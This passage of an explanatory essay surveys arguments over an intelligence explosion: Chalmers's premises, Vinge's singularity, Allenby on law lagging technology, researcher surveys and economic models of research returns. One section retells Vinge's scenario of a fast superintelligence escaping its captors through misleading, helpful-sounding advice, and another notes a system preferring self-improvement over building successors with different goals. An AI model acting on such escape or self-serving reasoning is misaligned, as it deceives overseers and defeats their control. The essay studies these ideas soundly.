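The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only as levels on an assumed scale of intelligence, and the choice of scale matters a great deal. If a series of systems scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale, it scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the base-2 logarithm of that scale. Both scales put the systems in the same order, but intelligence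 doubles with each generation on the first and rises by one point on the second. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to scales that match people's intuitions about intelligence. This restriction rules out little, because few people have firm intuitions about how many times more intelligent one system is than another.

His other reply is much better. He restates the argument without the concept of intelligence, using two abilities, G and H. G is any ability such that a system with more of it can create systems with more still. Programming ability might be an example. H is an ability people care about for its own sake, such as skill at science, and it must rise when G rises far enough. If such a pair exists, G will explode and H will rise with it.

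This version suits present-day AI better than the original. Current systems outperform nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, so there is no clear answer to whether one of them is "more intelligent than the most intelligent human". It is easier to judge whether a system is better than people at AI research. Progress in that research can even be measured in a natural unit, such as the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Halving that amount has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined.

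The drawback of the restated argument is its narrower conclusion. It predicts an explosion only in G, and every other ability has to be connected to G separately.

### Whether good designers follow from intelligent systems

Good included machine design among the intellectual activities at which his machine excels, so for him the connection between intelligence and design was true by definition. Chalmers has to argue for it, and his evidence is that fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person of his time would have created nothing important in the field.

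Thorstad objects that this example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have done his work. If so, a system could be more intelligent than its makers without being better at making AI. It is also unclear whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or whether his machines could design anything.

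The objection defeats the example but is weaker against the version with G and H. Developers can train a system for AI research directly instead of waiting for design skill to emerge from general intelligence, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle even begin with a system well below human level overall, if it was good enough at producing better versions of itself.

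A more lasting difficulty is the step from AI research to everything else. An explosion in programming ability might bring little improvement in, say, settling a border dispute or deciding which families most need housing. Chalmers answers that a good designer does not need an ability in order to build it into something else. The engineers who built Deep Blue, for example, could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. But every chess game ends in a result, so designers can tell whether a change has helped. People disagree about what a good housing decision is, and the consequences may take years to appear. The explosion would probably reach abilities with clear tests first, and much of the work of government has no such tests.

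The argument still works if G and H are only loosely connected. If G grows 10% per generation and must rise a thousandfold for H to rise a hundredfold, H takes 73 generations to get there, instead of the 49 it would take if it rose in proportion to G.

### Improving oneself or building a successor

In Good's 1965 argument, and in Chalmers's, each machine designs another one, whereas popular accounts often describe a program that rewrites its own code. The two processes may need different motives. In 1962 Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers also allows that AI+ systems might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was not in their interests.

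Bostrom expects almost any intelligent system to seek more intelligence, because intelligence helps achieve nearly any goal. This gives a system a stronger reason to improve itself than to build a successor, which might have different goals and would be better at pursuing them.

The machine's motives matter less while people direct the research. A company that tells an AI system to help design the next model supplies the motive, so the system needs only the skill and enough willingness to follow instructions. People and AI systems currently develop models in roughly this way, training a new model together instead of having an old model edit itself. Doubts about whether machines would want to improve themselves therefore do not rule out an intelligence explosion that their owners want.

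### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are decisions by people or machines not to go on. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely, though far from certain. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. A ban might also have to last indefinitely, since a single AI+ system that strongly valued creating more intelligent successors could restart the process. Chalmers replies that other AI+ systems could hold it back if they already existed.

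Chalmers does not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater. If AI+ systems tried hard in good conditions and still failed to build anything better, the third premise would be false. The qualifier "absent defeaters" can still sound like an excuse prepared in advance, but it does not cover every way the prediction could fail.

Chalmers admits that it is harder to distinguish a defeater from a lack of capacity when the obstacle is resources. Suppose AI+ systems could design better successors but could not get the chips to train them. The premise survives if the shortage counts as a defeater, but fails if it means the systems never had the capacity. Either way, a legislator who wants to know how likely superintelligence is must estimate the chance of a shortage, a war or a ban, and Chalmers's argument does not provide those estimates.

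### Software alone, or new chips as well

An intelligence explosion that needs only better software could move much faster than one that needs new factories. Yudkowsky describes a system that improves "without the need to build new chip factories first" by rewriting its own program and buying or stealing time on existing computers. By the time those gains run out, in his scenario, the system can design new manufacturing technology, starting with custom proteins that it orders from laboratories by email.

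What Chalmers calls the speed explosion depends entirely on new hardware. Suppose human-level AI systems take two years to design processors that run twice as fast, and each further doubling takes the same amount of work. Running on the new processors, they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985. Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion because a faster mind is not necessarily a better one.

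The calculation assumes that building the chips speeds up as much as designing them. If construction takes one of the original two years and does not get any faster, ten doublings take about twelve years instead of four, and each later doubling takes at least a year. Growth is still very rapid, but it is close to exponential rather than runaway. Thorstad notes that better hardware requires mines, manufacturing plants and large supplies of energy, among other things, and faster thinking helps only indirectly with any of these.

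Software-only improvement does not depend on factories, but it has its own limits. Benthall considers a system that makes predictions from data and finds four ways it could improve. It could calculate more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. It could also get better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. He concludes that a system cannot produce an intelligence explosion by rewriting itself, and that policy should focus on who can collect and store data.

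This shows that software has a ceiling on any given hardware and data, but not that existing systems are near it. Benthall's predictor also follows the rules of probability exactly or almost exactly, while real AI systems fall far short of that. Much ordinary AI research looks for designs that learn more from the same data, and an automated researcher could presumably do the same. How far it could get before it needed more chips for its experiments is a quantitative question that cannot be answered from definitions alone.

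Bostrom expected some quick gains from existing resources, such as spare computers and large libraries that a new system could read. A commenter in the reading group objected that these gains are one-off and that developers had probably used them up already. The objection has since become stronger for libraries, because developers now train models on enormous collections of text from the start.

### What AI researchers have thought of the argument

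Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015. They collected 352 replies in May and June 2016, a response rate of 21%. One question described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Asked whether this argument was broadly correct, 12% answered "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely".

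So half of them gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being right. But the question was about the speed of technological progress, and respondents were more doubtful about superintelligence itself. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years after reaching human level.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, though not everyone received every question. The median answer about the feedback loop was again around even (41% to 60%). Answers to other questions were much less settled. The date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. For automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same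 event, the date was 2116. Because answers are this sensitive to wording, the surveys are better evidence that researchers took the argument seriously than that it has a 50% chance of being right.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were still divided over whether an explosion is possible, when it might come and how dangerous it would be. The sample is too small and selective to give percentages for the whole field. The study's definition of an intelligence explosion also requires only exponential growth in AI capabilities, while most writers on the subject, according to Thorstad, have meant something faster. Two researchers could therefore expect the same future and still disagree about whether it includes an explosion.

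## The claim that the future can no longer be foreseen or governed

In his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge mostly took the intelligence explosion for granted and asked what it would mean for humans. He predicted in the abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might "wake up" as a superhuman mind, or a large network might do so together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but the first three all rely on better hardware, so they could fail together.

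Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Four years of that period remain, and the forecast looks much less far-fetched than it did halfway through.

In the essay, Vinge argued mainly by comparison with the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests each variation by letting creatures live or die. People can run such tests in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that could run such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. To humans, the change would look like "an exponential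 runaway beyond any hope of control", and it would mark a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge softened that last phrase within the year in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a revision for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. He wrote "our old models", which leaves room for new ones.

### Unpredictable, too fast and out of control

Vinge's phrases conflate three claims: that people cannot tell what will happen, that change happens faster than institutions can respond to it, and that nobody can alter the outcome. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

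Nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers, but the draw takes place on schedule and the state can cancel it. In March 2020, Covid-19 cases in several European countries were doubling about every three days, so a government that took a week to decide then faced about five times as many cases. That was too fast for ordinary lawmaking, yet the growth was easy to project and lockdowns reversed it. Sea level will go on rising for centuries because of warming that has already happened. Scientists predicted this decades ago and parliaments have plenty of time to discuss it, but nobody can now prevent it.

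An outcome can even become easier to foresee as it becomes harder to control. Someone who plays chess by post against a much stronger program, at one move a week, can predict with great confidence that they will lose, but cannot prevent it despite having plenty of time to think. The more one-sided the match, the safer the prediction and the less control the player has over the game. Evidence that people could foresee what a superintelligence would achieve therefore does not show that they could stop it.

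### What a forecaster could still know

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presents Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue as a proof. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be just as intelligent, which the definition of superintelligence rules out.

This argument rules out predicting every decision, but a person might still predict most of them. It also assumes that people predict using only their own abilities, but someone with a second copy of a chess program can often predict its moves by running the copy, without being any good at chess. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people could do better than chance, and that outcomes may be easier to predict than the steps towards them.

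Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, names this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable outcome after Vinge. In chess, for example, the standard Elo rating system predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 91% of the available points, and that a player rated 800 points above will score 99%. A spectator who knows only the two ratings can make that forecast, even if every move comes as a surprise.

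The forecast works because the spectator knows that both players want to win and what counts as winning. Without that knowledge, the spectator could not use the ratings to predict anything about the final board. Likewise, how much people could foresee of a world with a superintelligence would depend on how well they knew its goals. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom argued that people will create these systems and should be able to influence their values, which would then shape the world. This is a good answer to the claim of total unpredictability, but developers cannot yet reliably influence the values of such systems. The answer also helps less if the goal is vague, since "make people better off" fits a very large number of possible worlds.

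The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggested ruling out futures that would break the laws of physics, because even a superintelligence must obey them. This doesn't help a pensions minister who wants to know whether people will still have jobs in 2050, since physics permits both outcomes. Vinge's comparison with animals is stronger here than his critics allow, because the things a weaker mind cannot foresee may include those that matter most to it. A dog can predict very well when its owner will come home from work, but not that the family is about to move abroad.

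Later in the same essay, however, Vinge described minds that merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows, with human-level programs doing routine jobs inside larger minds. He also reasoned that an immortal mind would have to keep growing, because one of fixed capacity would come to look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He could defend these passages as speculation, but they are still attempts to model a world that is supposedly impossible to model.

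In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge noted in his reply that they objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He still felt drawn to the strong version, but defended a "mild form", in which progress would differ in kind from past progress and be harder to understand. He also described the sudden speed-up as a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and denied that anything would become infinite. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one scenario among several and called it "a little extreme".

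The mild form, that the period after 2040 is merely harder to foresee, is much easier to believe. It implies that governments should prepare for a wider range of outcomes and avoid commitments they cannot reverse, whereas planning would be pointless if nothing could be known about the period. Lawmakers are already in a similar position with human experts. The legal scholar Edward Rubin points out in *Beneficial Precaution* that outsiders cannot follow research in most technical fields, so policymakers have to act while some specialists call the singularity imminent and others call it science fiction.

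### Why Vinge thought control would be lost

People often control things they cannot predict. A patient may not know what a surgeon will recommend but can still refuse the operation. Vinge therefore needed a separate argument for the loss of control, and his essay contains two.

One argument is that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For each minute that passed for the captors, the prisoner would have about two years to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape. The argument depends on speed, which the captors could counter by running the system for one second and then spending a month studying its answer.

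That precaution would remove most of the system's usefulness. His other argument is that any restriction strict enough to be safe would make a system less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. A law against such machines would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". Chalmers heard the same reasoning at West Point.

The claim depends mostly on this second argument, which is about rivalry between people. The argument would apply equally to any dangerous technology that was profitable or militarily useful, intelligent or not. It also doesn't make the outcome inevitable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, although each had military reasons to want more of them, and the treaty lasted for thirty years. A similar agreement on AI might be harder to reach or verify, but that depends on politics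 and inspection methods, and the comparison with animals is not evidence about either.

Vinge thought that people had some influence before the singularity, writing that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". That freedom is useful only if someone can tell which conditions would lead to better results, so his practical advice also assumes the mild form of unpredictability.

### Allenby and the lag between technology and law

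The claim about speed bears most directly on present-day government. Brad Allenby, an environmental scientist at Arizona State University, applied it to existing institutions in a series of essays for the law school's blog. The first, *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity* (2021), begins with *Global Trends 2040* (2021), a long-range forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies.

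Allenby cites its findings that new technologies will spread "faster and faster", that people will increasingly demand more than governments and companies can deliver, and that many will turn to ethnic, religious or political groups for security. He treats the singularity as a scenario rather than a prediction, and reasons that if even intelligence analysts expect institutions to fail in this way, it is worth asking what the start of a singularity would look like.

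The forecast gives this reasoning only limited support, and the link to the singularity is Allenby's own. It lists disease, climate change and financial crises alongside new technology, and the National Intelligence Council also attributes the pressure on governments to demographic change, tight budgets and more empowered populations. A gap between what voters demand and what governments deliver can exist without any new technology, as when an ageing country cannot afford the pensions its voters want.

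This happens, he argues, because institutions process information and developed when the amount of it grew slowly. Now they are overwhelmed, and so are citizens, who fall back on intuition and on the stories their own group tells. The second essay, *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity, Part II* (Allenby, 2021), discusses the courts and "notice and comment", the procedure in which US agencies publish a draft rule and consider the public's responses before adopting it. Allenby argues that these take so long that accelerating change produces "an increasing decoupling of policy and regulation from reality".

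Law falls further and further behind technology, in proportion, only if the technology's percentage growth rate rises or lawmaking slows down. Suppose a rule takes four years to write. If the technology it covers doubles in power every two years, it will be four times as powerful when the rule takes effect. If it doubles every year, it will be 16 times as powerful. But as long as the doubling time and the time needed to write a rule stay the same, the next rule will be no more out of date than the last. Allenby asserts that change is accelerating, but his main evidence is a graph of the world's volume of information, taken from a 2009 article, and laws do not become obsolete in proportion to the amount of information people store.

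The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 shows how the law can lag behind technology. Storage was expensive at the time, and Congress assumed that nobody would leave messages on a server for long, so the Act let police obtain messages older than 180 days without a search warrant. Storage then predictably became cheap, and people began to keep their email for decades. Congress had ample time to amend the 180-day rule. In 2016, thirty years after the Act was passed, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill.

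In 2010, a federal appeals court had already reached much the same result by applying the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, which dates from 1791. The older, vaguer text worked better for email than the newer one. This is a difficulty for Allenby's view that legal systems suited to the conditions of 200 years ago have begun to fail.

Allenby's better example is the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government. He calls it obsolete because social media companies now decide, through their terms of service, who gets heard. This is a real problem, but it comes from the companies holding that power, and it would remain even if technology stopped changing.

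At the end of the first essay, Allenby lists possible signs that a singularity is beginning, including faster information technology, failing institutions and psychological stress, and judges that all of them are present. None of them involves a machine more intelligent than a person. Allenby largely concedes this when he writes that "It need not be the classic singularity scenario" for rapid change to bring down most institutions. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, makes a similar diagnosis without invoking the singularity, saying that automation and new manufacturing methods are bringing changes "faster than governments have historically been able to respond". Allenby's conclusion about existing institutions requires only that law lag behind technology.

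Superintelligence would matter more to his remedies. He wants institutions that learn almost in real time and have AI built in from the start, and he suggests that something like China's social credit system, if well designed, might serve as a channel for public input. In the third essay, *Cue the Network*, Allenby (2021) asks whether fast technology now favours "soft authoritarianism" over pluralism. These proposals assume that people can compare systems of government and choose one that will work. Allenby says that the future paths of nearly all the relevant systems are "entirely unpredictable", yet in the same essay he rules out Europe, India, Japan and Russia as leading models. His argument, like Vinge's, depends on the future being partly foreseeable.

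Slow institutions can also govern fast processes. Computers trade shares faster than any official can read a screen, which is part of what Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, calls "time compression". US exchanges therefore normally halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Regulators and exchanges agreed on that rule at their usual pace, and it halted trading four times in March 2020. The method works only for a kind of event that someone has foreseen, so a government could not rely on it if change were both too fast to answer and too strange to anticipate.

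## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to find improvements faster than improvements become harder to find. Good took this for granted, Chalmers addressed it with his proportionality thesis, and Bostrom assumed it when he supposed that recalcitrance, his term for how hard a system is to improve, would fall. In an equation from the economics of research, whether the condition holds depends on the relative size of two numbers.

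### The threshold

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to model growth when discoveries become harder to make. With R for research effort, it is:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the research effort raises output by only 74%. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the percentage growth once the technology is four times as good.

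With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Self-improvement changes this because progress adds researchers. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows, the equation then becomes:

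dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β. The table shows growth on either side of that threshold when the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ−β = 0.2 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 87% | 100% | 115% |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 2 years |
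| Time to improve a thousandfold | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time to improve a millionfold | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Time to reach infinity | 3.9 years | never | never |

If the first doubling takes six months and λ−β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so an infinite number of them would take just under four years in total. If λ−β is −0.2, progress never stops, but after ten doublings the next one takes four times as long as the first.

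The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, the software has improved 4.5-fold in the first case, 4-fold in the second and 3.7-fold in the third. A measurement error of 25% could lead a company to misjudge which side of the threshold it is on.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil that research runs into a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, whose structure becomes harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate one, or an equivalent built from scratch. He thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.

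Developers have since made most of their progress by building systems from scratch, so the difficulty of neuroscience has mattered much less than Allen expected. His general point, that β is above zero, could be just as true of research on neural networks.

Thorstad makes the most thorough case for doubt, giving five reasons that start with the burden of proof. Supporters predict rapid growth that lasts until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, and he thinks only very strong evidence could make this credible. That standard is reasonable for growth over many orders of magnitude, but less so for a few years of acceleration. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow the process. For example, he notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

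His other two reasons concern the returns to research. One is that good ideas become harder to find, which he compares to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

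Thorstad cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, which found that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. He does allow that machines can absorb a large body of existing knowledge more easily than people can.

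This is strong evidence that β is above zero, which many supporters of the hypothesis already accept. It does not show that β is greater than λ, and the semiconductor figures suggest that β is smaller. Because chips improved at a steady rate, the extra effort must have roughly offset the extra difficulty. Transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. So λ × 4.2 equals β × 21.5, and λ is about five times as large as β.

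Chip research would therefore be well above the threshold if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip and factories could keep up. Thorstad correctly warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement, but the number of researchers also compounds over those cycles.

### Whether more computing means more intelligence

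A supporter's argument therefore requires that better hardware or software produce a corresponding increase in research effort. Thorstad's remaining objection is that it probably does not, because intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-millionfold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks anyone who would to explain what that means.

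Thorstad also relies on a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. He invites supporters to suggest other measures that show exponential gains, and says nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* addresses this question for chess and Go, where researchers measure performance with Elo ratings. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points gives a player odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and neither description is obviously the right one.

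Scores with a maximum cause a similar problem. If a system's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the second gain looks much smaller than the first, yet each step makes errors ten times rarer. One now widely used measure, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, does grow exponentially. It estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which AI systems fail about half the time. However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a system could complete tasks of any length in METR's tests and still lack abilities such as creativity or learning from few examples.

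Choosing a different scale cannot settle whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down, because that depends on how much useful research a more advanced system gets done. Suppose research effort grows as A^c, where c is 1 if doubling A also doubles the effort. Growth then speeds up if cλ > β. For chips, where λ/β is about 5, c only has to exceed 0.19, so doubling the transistor count must raise research effort by more than about 14%. But if each doubling adds the same fixed amount of effort, as a linear trend would imply, any β above zero eventually slows growth.

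Thorstad's objection is thus decisive if research effort follows something like an Elo rating, and weak if it follows the number of researchers. The second possibility is plausible for today's AI, because a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its best system. But copies are useful only if each one is good enough. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. They also say there is hardly any evidence on whether doubling a researcher's intelligence is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers.

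### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad also objects that this example covers a single moment at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. A high return in the 1940s is weak evidence of a high return after dozens of rounds of improvement. This is a good objection to Chalmers's evidence, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false.

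Bostrom gave several reasons to expect that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence, would be low. A company that had emulated a human brain might quickly find ways to make the emulation run faster. Developers might give an AI system a much larger library or better hardware. Thorstad accepts that this could happen but sees no reason why the gains should continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a level of general reasoning at which it could improve itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions only restate the hypothesis.

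Bostrom argued for hyperbolic growth by supposing that AI capability had doubled every 18 months, roughly as computing power has under Moore's law, while research effort stayed constant. Thorstad replies that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, and he infers that the recalcitrance of hardware, meaning its resistance to improvement, had risen.

He is right about the effort, but his inference does not work for transistor counts. Effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per additional transistor fell roughly 165,000-fold. Bostrom's assumptions give growth with p = 2. Correcting for the increase in effort lowers p to about 1.8, and growth is still hyperbolic.

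Thorstad's remaining objection is that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. If intelligence rises by one unit each time the transistor count doubles, recalcitrance did rise 18-fold, and the explosion does not happen. Bostrom had no evidence that capability had kept pace with hardware, which he needed to support his argument.

### Estimates for AI software

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has estimated how likely AI progress is to accelerate after AI systems take over AI research. Its *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* distinguishes three feedback loops, which work through better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. Forethought's 2025 estimates were about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain the acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

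This order fits the semiconductor figures, in which λ is well above β. Building another factory of the same design also needs no new ideas, so the growing difficulty of discovery matters less there. The software loop could run fastest, but Forethought gives roughly even odds on whether it would speed up or slow down.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which two feedback loops reinforce each other. Research in one sector makes researchers in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

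Growth in computing power can offset a slowdown in software research. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1 for software, so software progress would slow down on a fixed stock of computers. Now suppose that the stock of computing power doubles once for every four doublings of software efficiency. Research effort then grows as A^1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 equals 1, which is exactly enough to keep growth exponential. Any faster growth in computing power would make progress accelerate. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a mathematical singularity within six years. That timing depends on how strongly each sector helps the others, which is hard to measure.

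Forethought's narrower study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, uses a model that keeps computing power fixed. The results depend partly on how much faster research becomes when AI first takes over, and partly on the returns to research after that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the study complained that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses from five employees of AI companies, and that the estimate of how much researchers duplicate each other's work had no clear justification. The commenter worried that people would mistake the model's formality for evidence. The complaint is fair for any prediction of dates, although a model can still show which of its inputs matter most.

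Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, tried to estimate the returns empirically. They used the ratio λ/β, which is greater than 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. In their first method, they measured research effort by the number of papers published in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The central estimates were all above 1, but the uncertainty was large enough to include values on both sides of 1.

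For their second method, they used figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth in effort must exactly offset the growth in difficulty, as it did for chips. The ratio λ/β is then the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. All the rates below are continuously compounded:

- OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, or about 3.7-fold.
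- Its staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or about 2.3-fold.
- Computing received a weight of 0.67 in research effort, based on its estimated share of research spending, and staff received the rest.
- Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, or about threefold.

Research effort therefore grew at a rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, which is 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a λ/β of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

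That figure still assumes that research effort would rise in proportion to the number of AI researchers, but they would have to share a fixed amount of computing power for their experiments. If computing has a weight of two thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only about 26%, so c in the earlier formula is one third. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides all their estimates of returns by three, which puts them below 1. If researchers cannot substitute for computing power at all beyond some point, software alone cannot produce an explosion, whatever λ and β are.

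They do not claim to have refuted the explosion, because their data are poor. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research that the company benefits from. For example, many language models use "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, which draw heavily on earlier work in computer vision. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort and raise λ/β.

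Jones's equation may also be wrong for this purpose. Economists developed it for whole economies that grow by a few per cent a year, not for a research workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a few years. It puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time, so in the equation an enormous workforce makes enormous progress almost at once. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

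### What measured progress reveals

The estimate just below 1 depends heavily on how quickly software is improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues put many tests of AI systems on a single scale. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test, and separate the gains due to more computing power from those due to better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the training computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

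*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives an estimate ten times higher. A critic commented that this was mainly because it included Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient software, so later models could match them with far less. β more closely describes improvement on the most efficient model than catching up with an inefficient one.

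With OpenAI's research effort still growing at 1.15 a year, the three rates give very different results.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | λ/β | λ/β after the two-thirds reduction for fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Before the reduction, raising the yearly gain in software efficiency from threefold to sixfold is enough to cross the threshold. After the reduction, the gain would have to be about 32-fold. Evidence on how much computing power limits research is therefore at least as important as evidence on how fast software is improving.

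Developers who need fewer operations to train the final model may still need a great many for the experiments that show them how to reduce that number. A company can therefore improve its software quickly and still be far from an intelligence explosion that requires no additional computers.

Estimating λ/β requires knowing how fast research effort grew as well as how fast software improved. A sixfold yearly improvement in software could come from high returns or from companies rapidly hiring people and buying chips. Some of the measured improvement may also come from better training data. Ho and Whitfill suggest that this would make an explosion less likely, and they recommend experiments to find out, including some that give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

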